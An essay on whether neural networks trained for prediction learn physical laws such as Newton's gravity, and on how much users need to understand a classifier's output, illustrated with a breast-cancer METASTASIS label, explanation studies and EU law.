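For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and had the network choose one, which made it in effect a classifier with 7,000 classes per coordinate. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline which assumed the planets hadn't moved when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

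The network did badly on the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its outputs. They ran the search on five samples, which they called galaxies. Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, and r is the distance between them:

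| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't include the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues applied the same search to a simple method that based each prediction on the two known cases with the most similar true masses, positions and velocities. The search found Newton's law in all five samples, so it can succeed when the predictions are good.

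But the control had an advantage because it received the masses. A planet's mass almost cancels out of its orbit, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Two of their other results are better evidence. In the test on our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which made its mass irrelevant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair move noticeably, so their orbits reveal the masses. The search then gave m₁/e^r, which is simpler but still wrong.

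Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each galaxy. But the five galaxies were random samples of one fine-tuned network's outputs, so a single function produced them all. The formulas more likely differ because this function was too irregular for any short formula to fit. The network still failed to apply Newton's law, but the differences aren't evidence that it constructed five separate laws.

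They also tried three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without labelling these numbers as forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. All three could have produced Newton's law if prompted for it, so a model that fails the test may have learned the law but failed to identify where it applies.

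### Whether fine-tuning erased the law

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it could destroy what the researcher is trying to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this objection by repeating the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the values in one of its layers, to the true forces.

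On 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range, the probe's predicted forces correlated at 0.91 with the true ones. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A weighted sum of the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the network had already done part of the computation from positions to forces. Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened the network's representation of speed and distance. They attribute this partly to narrow data, since every star in the fine-tuning set had the same mass. That explanation fits the solar system test better than the larger test, in which the stars' masses varied.

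Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict simulated supernovae. The networks predicted badly, and linear probes accordingly found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy. After full fine-tuning, the correlation with the true energy rose to 0.71 because the network learned to predict the energy during the fine-tuning itself.

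The objection is therefore serious, but a successful probe doesn't establish that the network used gravity. A table of planetary positions also contains enough information for someone to calculate the forces, but it isn't a theory of gravity. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that when several descriptions can be read from a network, a probe can't show which one the network uses. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe was also only partly Newton's, with a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass.

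Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrate the weakness of probes with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They gave a controller a perfect record of the cart's state but added errors to its rule for what happens next. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, while the controller got worse at its task. They propose a stricter requirement:

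f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Applying the network's own update rule to its representation of the current state should give its representation of the true next state: f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)). Here s is the state of the world, a is an action, f is the true rule for the next state, r turns a state into the network's internal representation, and f̂ is the network's rule for updating that representation. Different states must also have different representations.

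DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, three systems that learn to control simulated objects, were tested on a pendulum, a cart and a two-jointed arm. None solved its task by modelling the motion accurately. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could score well even when their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps, perhaps because other parts of the system compensated. When the systems learned from images, they estimated velocity much less accurately than position. The environments are simple and follow known laws, so their complexity is unlikely to explain the failures.

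### Ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed and try to explain why. One cause was the division of space into 7,000 intervals. The network starts training without any information about which intervals are close together, so it has to learn this. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned this only roughly. A network that doesn't know accurately where the intervals are in relation to each other can't calculate distances accurately, and so can't calculate 1/r² accurately either.

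They therefore trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, adding some noise so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the forces less well, with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² for the forces rose to about 0.999, and the ellipse was harder to recover.

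The reason two positions favour forces is visible in a standard approximation for the next position:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend caused by gravity. A network that receives only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute something close to the acceleration. Liu and colleagues didn't build gravity into the network, but they did build in the assumption that the recent past is enough to predict the planet's motion.

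The networks with more history also predicted better, so an engineer choosing by prediction error would have picked one that represented ellipses. This is direct evidence that training for prediction alone can favour a description of the orbit over the law that produces it. Failing to find forces in a network therefore doesn't show that it has no model. Freeborn argues that Kepler gained real understanding when he derived the planets' positions in the sky from a geometric model, and a network that represents ellipses has something similar.

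The network succeeded with two positions, but every simulated system had a star of the same mass, so it never had to work out how the force depends on the star's mass. It couldn't have done so from two positions anyway, since measuring an acceleration takes at least three. These experiments therefore don't test whether a network could handle a star of a different mass, as Newton's law can.

### Recovering gravity with help

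Three years before the transformer experiment, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravity from the real solar system. They used 30 years of NASA data on the positions of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a network in which a function represented the force between each pair of bodies, and one adjustable number represented each body's mass.

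Symbolic regression on the force function tested more than 100 million formulas. The one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

F = −GM₁M₂**r**/r³

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and r is its length. This is Newton's law, since dividing the arrow by r³ leaves a force proportional to 1/r². Lemos and colleagues then fitted the masses again with this formula in place of the network, and the average error in the masses fell from about 9% to 1.6%. The masses of Mercury and Venus remained hard to estimate, as they have no moons and hardly affect anything else.

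The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, which is good evidence that the search found something about the solar system and not only about the network. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the method also found a new formula for the concentration of dark matter in a simulation, so the method isn't limited to laws that people already know.

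But the researchers had supplied much of the physics. They built in Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass, and his third, that two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions. They assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies and that the law is the same in every place and direction. They chose coordinates suited to a force that depends on distance, and they set the search to favor simple formulas. The search then had to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the discovery was possible only with this kind of prior knowledge.

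### Models built from mechanisms

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, want machines to learn more of this structure themselves. They propose "mechanistic world models", which store what they learn as reusable mechanisms. An ordinary world model is a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, often in response to an action, and it may do this with one large function that nobody can take apart. Their proposal divides the work into three parts:

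| Part | What it contains | Example from a solar system |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The quantities that describe a system | Each body's mass, position and velocity |
| Mechanisms | Rules that connect kinds of variable | Two masses and a distance determine a force |
| Structure | Which variables each rule applies to | The rule applies to the sun and the earth, and also to the earth and the moon |

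The machine would have to learn all three parts from data from many systems, by making the following total as small as possible:

complexity of the variables and mechanisms + failure to reuse mechanisms + prediction error

Ordinary training minimises only the last term, or adds a complexity penalty unrelated to mechanisms. The additional terms are meant to favour a few rules that apply widely. If such a model worked, its user could change the star's mass without changing the rule for gravity. The model could also combine known mechanisms into a new hypothesis and suggest an experiment to test it.

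Posner and colleagues compare ten existing systems with this design and conclude that none fully implements it. They concede that ordinary predictors might acquire some of these properties through scale alone. Their case against waiting for this relies partly on the orbit experiment, which is less clear-cut after the later replies. They also cite evidence from biology that large networks trained on gene activity in single cells did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

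A preference for simple, reusable mechanisms can't replace the right data. If a machine had only the needle readings and the storms from the weather diary, "a low needle brings storms" would be the simplest mechanism, and it might be reusable in every town with a barometer. For this reason, *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) adds experiments to the idea of mechanistic world models. In Murphy's system, a language model proposes explicit equations, a statistical procedure weighs them against the data, and the system chooses the next experiment to distinguish between the leading candidates.

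In one simulated chemical reaction, the system found the true form of the law after 15 experiments. In another, the rate kept rising with the concentration of a substance, but the system wrongly proposed a law in which the rate levels off. Murphy judges the system by how well it predicts new experiments rather than by whether it finds the one true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can give similar predictions even under intervention. Passing his tests therefore supports using a model for the interventions tested, but the parts of the model may still not match the parts of the world.

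### Newer systems and unfamiliar laws

Some recent video generators do better than the orbit experiment might suggest. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six of them to predict how a hanging object moves when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The training objective measured only how well their output matched the videos, not whether it obeyed physics. One of the six, Wan, also predicted the motion of new objects under new earthquakes.

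When the object started at an angle of 60 degrees, five of the six generators followed the true motion if given the preceding two seconds of video, but only Wan did so from a single frame. A single frame doesn't show how fast something is moving, so the other four may have had a usable rule for the motion but lacked the object's speed. This is evidence that training for prediction can produce more than a replay of old videos. But Li and colleagues tested only whether the generators could continue the motion, whereas Vafa and colleagues asked for a different quantity, so a generator could pass Li's test and still fail Vafa's.

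Both tests compare a network with a law the researcher already has in mind, a limitation Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. *MultiEcho* (2026) instead varies the physical conditions and records a trained system's complete response before choosing which physical quantity to examine. It aims to find the law the system follows, whether or not that is a law of nature.

Language models can be asked to find a law and state it, but they have already read about known laws such as Newton's. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests them in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as gravity that fades unusually quickly or invisible particles. The model places test particles, watches how they move, and revises its hypothesis over several rounds. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, the model needs a program whose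 error is below 10% of the variation in the particles' paths and an explanation that scores at least nine out of ten on a rubric written by experts.

In May 2026, the strongest of 11 models passed about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where they had to discover something hidden, such as an unseen kind of particle or an extra dimension. Newer models may do better. *DiscoverPhysics* also describes NewtonBench, a set of 324 problems with altered versions of known laws, on which leading models had solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks. In November, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) used NewtonBench and graded the form of each proposed law separately from its predictions.

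Grading predictions and explanations separately matters because, in *DiscoverPhysics*, the model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. It also gained less from additional rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it tended to fit the new data without changing its account of how the world worked.

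## Judging whether an output is understood well enough for its use

How much someone needs to understand about a classifier's output depends on what they plan to do with it. If a network like Pizzochero and Ratti's produces the label METASTASIS, meaning that breast cancer has spread to a lymph node, a pathologist can act on the label without knowing the laws of cancer.

### Relying on a label and understanding it

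Suppose pathologists have compared the network's labels with their own on thousands of recent slides from one laboratory and found few mistakes. They have good reason to rely on its label for the next slide from that laboratory, even if nobody knows which features of the slide the network uses. If an engineer discovers that a different network outputs METASTASIS whenever the stain is dark, she understands that network well enough to know she shouldn't rely on it. A biologist might use either network to find samples worth studying, then discover by experiment a protein that helps cancer cells leave the breast. He would then understand metastasis better, even if he didn't understand the network.

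It is easy to confuse whether a neural network can explain a disease with whether some method can explain the network. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, survey what philosophers have written about methods for explaining neural networks. They warn that a single paper will often discuss both questions and use "model" for both the network and the simplified account of it.

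### Tests of understanding

People are poor judges of how much they understand. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how each one worked. People typically gave themselves lower ratings afterwards. Páez therefore follows philosophers who define understanding by what a person can do. One of them, Petri Ylikoski, argues that when we judge someone's understanding, we judge their performance rather than guess at what is in their head.

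Functional understanding of a classifier means knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs, with or without knowing what happens in between. A tester can check for it by showing someone a slide and its label, altering the slide, and asking the person to predict the new label before running the classifier. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation, as opposed to forward simulation, in which the person predicts the output for an unaltered case. The person's score should be compared with a baseline, because if 90 of 100 alterations leave the label unchanged, someone who doesn't understand the classifier can still be right 90% of the time by always answering "no change".

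Objectual understanding is a grasp of a whole system or subject, including how its parts depend on one another. In one philosopher's example, a passenger who has memorised one route on the New York subway understands little of the system, while someone who can find another way when a station closes understands more. Páez counts the ability to fix, improve or game a system as a sign of understanding. An engineer could show objectual understanding of a neural network by identifying which part of the network or its training data causes a certain kind of mistake, changing that part, and checking that the mistakes stop and the other labels stay right.

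Páez thinks people can get this kind of understanding from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network, such as a short decision tree. The surrogate is false in places, but so is the Newtonian physics that engineers use to understand why a bridge collapsed. Knoks and Raleigh agree that a simplified model can provide some genuine understanding. They add that engineers know what their physics leaves out, whereas users of a surrogate usually don't know what it leaves out or when that will matter.

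Explanatory understanding means understanding why something is so. According to Knoks and Raleigh, Will Fleisher holds that a person has it only if they accept an explanation and can use what it says about causes. The natural test is to ask the person what would happen if a cause changed, and then change it to check their answer. Henk de Regt has proposed testing whether scientists can see roughly what follows from a theory without calculating, which requires no experiment. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

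De Regt accepts that standards of intelligibility change. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers generally found it unintelligible that one body could move another without touching it, but after Newton's success physicists came to accept that gravity acts across empty space. Because these standards change, de Regt's test is a good guide to whether scientists can work with a theory but a weaker guide to whether the theory is right. An experiment is a better check of that when the user can run one.

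Each test can apply to the network or to the disease:

| Kind of understanding | Test on the network | Test on the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Predict the label after someone darkens the stain | Predict how often tumours of a given size will have spread |
| Objectual | Find and repair the cause of a group of mistakes | Trace the steps from breast to lymph node and say where a drug could interrupt them |
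| Explanatory | Say how the label will change if one internal value changes, then change it | Say how blocking a protein will affect the spread of cancer in mice, then block it |

Someone could pass every test in the middle column and fail every test in the last, because the factors that produce a network's output need not be the ones that explain the phenomenon itself.

### Whether explanations help people

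Many researchers who develop explanations never test them on users. Páez cites a 2021 survey by Mark Keane and colleagues, who found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

Existing studies have found modest benefits from explanations. In 2020, Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict how a network would classify new photographs. Those who had seen saliency maps for similar photographs were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others. In the same year, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 trained students. One of these, LIME, improved the students' predictions by about 11 percentage points when the classifier predicted people's income from a table of facts about them. It made no clear difference when the classifier judged film reviews. The students' ratings of an explanation were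 a poor guide to whether it had helped them.

A doctor, by contrast, usually needs to notice when the label is wrong. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. Predictions from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if heat maps came with them. Predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that found pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them.

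The heat maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an alert clinician could have taken them as a warning. The difference of about two points could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is still possible, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients, but the heat maps did not reliably protect against a bad model.

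Explanations in words can lead people to rely more on wrong answers. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the model also gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself.

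Sources and contradictions give people something to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that explanations reduced people's reliance on an AI's wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Their five studies had 731 participants, some of whom solved mazes with an AI's help. So an explanation may help a pathologist if it leads her to a cluster of tumour cells that she can look at herself, but it may do harm if it only makes the label sound reasonable.

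Recent studies examine the reasons that language models give for their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had people and language models predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that a model's written chain of thought helps substantially more in predicting its answers than a description of which features mattered. But such studies often use language models in place of human participants, because studies with people are hard to scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these stand-ins can bypass the explanation. For example, a model that can work out the likely answer from the question alone will predict well even if the explanation is poor, so its success is poor evidence that the explanation would help a doctor.

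### When a good record is enough

If explanations seldom help people catch errors, perhaps doctors should ask for accuracy instead, as the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. London thinks that insisting on explanations could lead to deaths if the explainable system is less accurate, and that medical theories are often too uncertain to deserve much trust.

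The heart drugs encainide and flecainide illustrate his worry about theories. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, and the drugs suppress them, so doctors had a plausible reason to expect fewer deaths. But in a trial that reported its first results in 1989, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo.

But doctors know that aspirin works because trials compared patients who took it with patients who didn't. Researchers have often tested a classifier only on stored images, which is weaker evidence that using it will help anyone. London's comparison works best when they have run a trial of the classifier too. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, radiologists who used an AI system to read mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for radiologists who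 read them in the usual way. The radiologists using AI also had 44% fewer readings to do. A clinic like those in the trial has good reason to use the system, even if it knows little about the network's weights.

The philosopher Juan Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma defend a similar position, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Knoks and Raleigh list the signs of such a process that Durán and Jongsma recommend looking for:

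- methods for verifying the system
- robustness analysis, which means testing it under a range of conditions
- its history of successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also say that a trustworthy output doesn't by itself justify acting on it. A patient with a correct METASTASIS label may still be too frail for surgery, or may not want it.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but not by a record of accuracy alone. Networks with equally good test scores can behave very differently in use, so scientists can't tell from the scores which networks to trust. In some kinds of data, unusual cases are also so varied, and together so common, that even a large test will miss many of them.

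Duede then asks whether scientists could trust a network as they trust an instrument. People trust a Geiger counter because a physical process, a cascade of electrons in a gas, connects its reading to the radioactive particle that set it off. They don't always need a theory of that process. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody had an adequate account of how light bends in glass. Computer simulations depend less on physical processes, but scientists can check the principles behind their equations. Duede argues that a trained network is a mathematical function that no such process connects to the world, and that nobody can state the principles it follows.

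Duede also rejects the comparison with experts. A physicist can believe a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because someone can check the proof. If a network has reasons for its labels, nobody can check them in this way. He concludes that trust in networks needs a new kind of justification, and he sees a promising start in experiments on the networks themselves.

The comparison with Galileo's telescope is less damaging than Duede suggests, because a physical process does connect the tissue to the network's input. Light passes through the tissue into a scanner, and the network computes its label from the resulting pixels. But the user lacks assurance about inputs that fall between the tested ones. A mercury thermometer that is right at 20 and 30 degrees will be very nearly right at 25, whereas a network may label two slides correctly and mislabel a third that looks to a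 person like something in between. Users therefore need robustness analysis, which is already on Durán and Jongsma's list. Duede's objection succeeds against anyone who relies on a single accuracy figure, but less clearly against someone who has also tested the network under the conditions that are likely to vary.

It is hard to decide which conditions to test, and Knoks and Raleigh think robustness analysis of neural networks is so far only a promise. They suggest that the risk of surprises is small for standardised scans of one organ. This seems too optimistic, since chest X-rays are fairly standardised and some networks still learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Pathologists can at least name things that vary between laboratories, such as the stain, the scanner and the thickness of the slice, and test each one.

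A record is therefore enough when the user needs to know only the class, new cases resemble those behind the record, and someone will discover mistakes in time to respond. Duede himself accepts that a network's opacity doesn't matter where people can verify its outputs independently. A pathologist who looks at every slide labelled METASTASIS is verifying outputs in this way, but she won't catch the metastases the network missed unless she also looks at the other slides.

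### Tasks that need comprehensible knowledge

In 2008, the journalist Chris Anderson wrote that with enough data, scientists would no longer need theories. Boon (2020) takes this claim seriously in *How scientists are brought back into science*. If Robert Boyle had given a machine his measurements of the pressure and volume of air, it might have predicted new readings without anyone stating a gas law. Boon concedes that people who think science only has to fit the observations have little reason to object.

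Boon objects because people use knowledge for much more than prediction. They also use it to decide which questions are worth asking, recognise what kind of problem they face, notice that it resembles another, and design ways to change things. Boon argues that these tasks require knowledge people can comprehend. For example, someone who knows the gas law can see that a sealed can may burst in a fire and that a valve would prevent this, even if the data contained no cans, fires or valves.

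Even the data depend on such knowledge. Boon's example is the statement that lead melts at 327.5 °C, which doesn't show the concepts and assumptions behind it. To get this number from many thermometer readings, scientists needed the concepts of temperature and melting point. They also had to assume that lead always melts at the same temperature under the same conditions, and attribute the scatter in their readings to the apparatus.

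Her division of labour between people and machines now looks dated. She wrote that machine learning doesn't give people theories and concepts they can use, but language models now generate hypotheses in words and design experiments to test them. Her argument about the tasks still holds. Designing a treatment requires information about causes, whether a person or an AI system does it, and the people who check an AI system's proposal need that information in a form they can follow.

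This argument is compatible with London's, because a clinic can act on a label alone only if someone else has done the work that Boon describes. Researchers already know which operations and drugs help patients whose cancer has spread, so a surgeon who sees the label METASTASIS knows which treatments to consider. If a network sorted patients into two new groups that matched no known disease, its labels could be just as reliable, but a surgeon wouldn't know how to treat the patients in either group.

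Ratti suggests that scientists still have control over a method that uses machine learning if they can show that it meets their field's standards and trace how it reached a result in terms their field accepts. Biologists can do both with the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA, because they can check and explain each step. Tracing is harder when a network computes its own features. Ratti treats control as a matter of degree, and he thinks it makes problems easier to spot but doesn't guarantee a correct result.

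### What European law requires

People affected by a label sometimes have a legal right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that under the EU's data protection law, the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the assessor had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much of it the customer can see.

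Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. People have this right when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement, except those that control critical infrastructure.

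Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amending law that the EU published in July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postpones the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms both start dates. The amendment does not change Article 86, so people formally have the right it grants now, but a company might reply that no system yet counts as high-risk under Annex III.

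Both rights concern why the machine or the decision-maker reached a result. The court's suggestion about different data also partly covers what would have to be different for the label to change. Neither right entitles people to learn why they belong to the class. A customer might learn that a higher recorded income would have led to a better score, but not whether people with that income are more likely to pay their phone bills, or why.

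A patient with the label METASTASIS would probably get little from either right. The ruling concerns automated decisions, whereas a pathologist would normally confirm this diagnosis. Article 86 covers one part of the AI Act, and medical devices generally fall under another. The patient's doctor may still owe her an explanation under medical law or ethics.

### Three users of the label METASTASIS

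Someone who has to decide whether they understand the label well enough can work through these checks in order:

1. Write down the use, and which "why" question it depends on, if any.
2. Compare the slides behind the test figures with the slides that the network will label in use.
3. Count the mistakes that matter for this use, allowing for how common metastases are there.
4. If the use depends on how the network works, predict its labels on altered slides before running it.
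5. If the use depends on how cancer works, test the idea on cells, animals or patients.
6. Decide which results would end the use, and who will look for them.

Suppose a screening clinic wants pathologists to read the most suspicious slides first. It only needs to answer why anyone should believe the label, so it can skip the fourth and fifth checks if the network does well on the clinic's own slides. The third check is easy to get wrong because the share of correct labels depends on how common metastases are. Suppose the network detects 95% of metastases and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy nodes. In a test set where half of the images are cancerous, 95% of METASTASIS labels will be right. If 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients have metastases, the network will find 95 of them and raise 45 false alarms, so only 68% of the labels will be right. If 20 patients have metastases, the figure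 will be 28%.

The clinic can tolerate these false alarms because a pathologist will look at each slide. A heat map may save her time by pointing to the suspicious cells, even if it is a poor account of how the network works. But the clinic would need much better evidence before it let anyone skip the slides that the network didn't label. To be 95% confident that the network misses fewer than 1% of metastases, the clinic would have to test it on about 300 patients with metastases and find no misses.

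A developer who has to make the network work in a new hospital needs to know why it gives its outputs. If she believes that it relies on the shape of the cell nuclei and ignores the stain, she can test this by changing the colours on a few hundred slides, writing down the labels she expects, and then running the network. She needs a pathologist to confirm that the changes wouldn't alter a diagnosis. If many labels change, she was wrong about the network. She could retrain it on slides with varied stains and repeat the test, but she would also need slides from a hospital she hasn't used before, because their colours may differ in ways she didn't think of.

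A cancer biologist might use the label only to sort stored slides, so that he can compare tumours that spread with tumours that didn't. Even for this, good average accuracy may not be enough, because he needs to know the error rate for each kind of cancer he compares. Lobular breast cancer cells, for example, often spread singly through the lymph node and are easy to miss. Suppose he has slides from 1,000 patients with lobular cancer and 1,000 with the more common ductal kind, and the cancer has spread in 300 patients in each group. If the network finds 95% of the ductal metastases but only 70% of the lobular ones, he will count 285 and 210, false alarms aside, and may wrongly conclude that lobular cancer spreads less often.

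If he wants to know why the cancer spreads, he needs the fifth check. Suppose he finds that the network relies on a shortage of immune cells around the tumour cells in the node. It is a reasonable hypothesis that this shortage allows cancer to spread, but the slide shows the node after the cancer arrived, and the tumour may have driven the immune cells away. To find out, he would have to reduce the number of immune cells in the lymph nodes of some mice before their tumours spread, leave other mice untreated, and count how many nodes the cancer reaches in each group.
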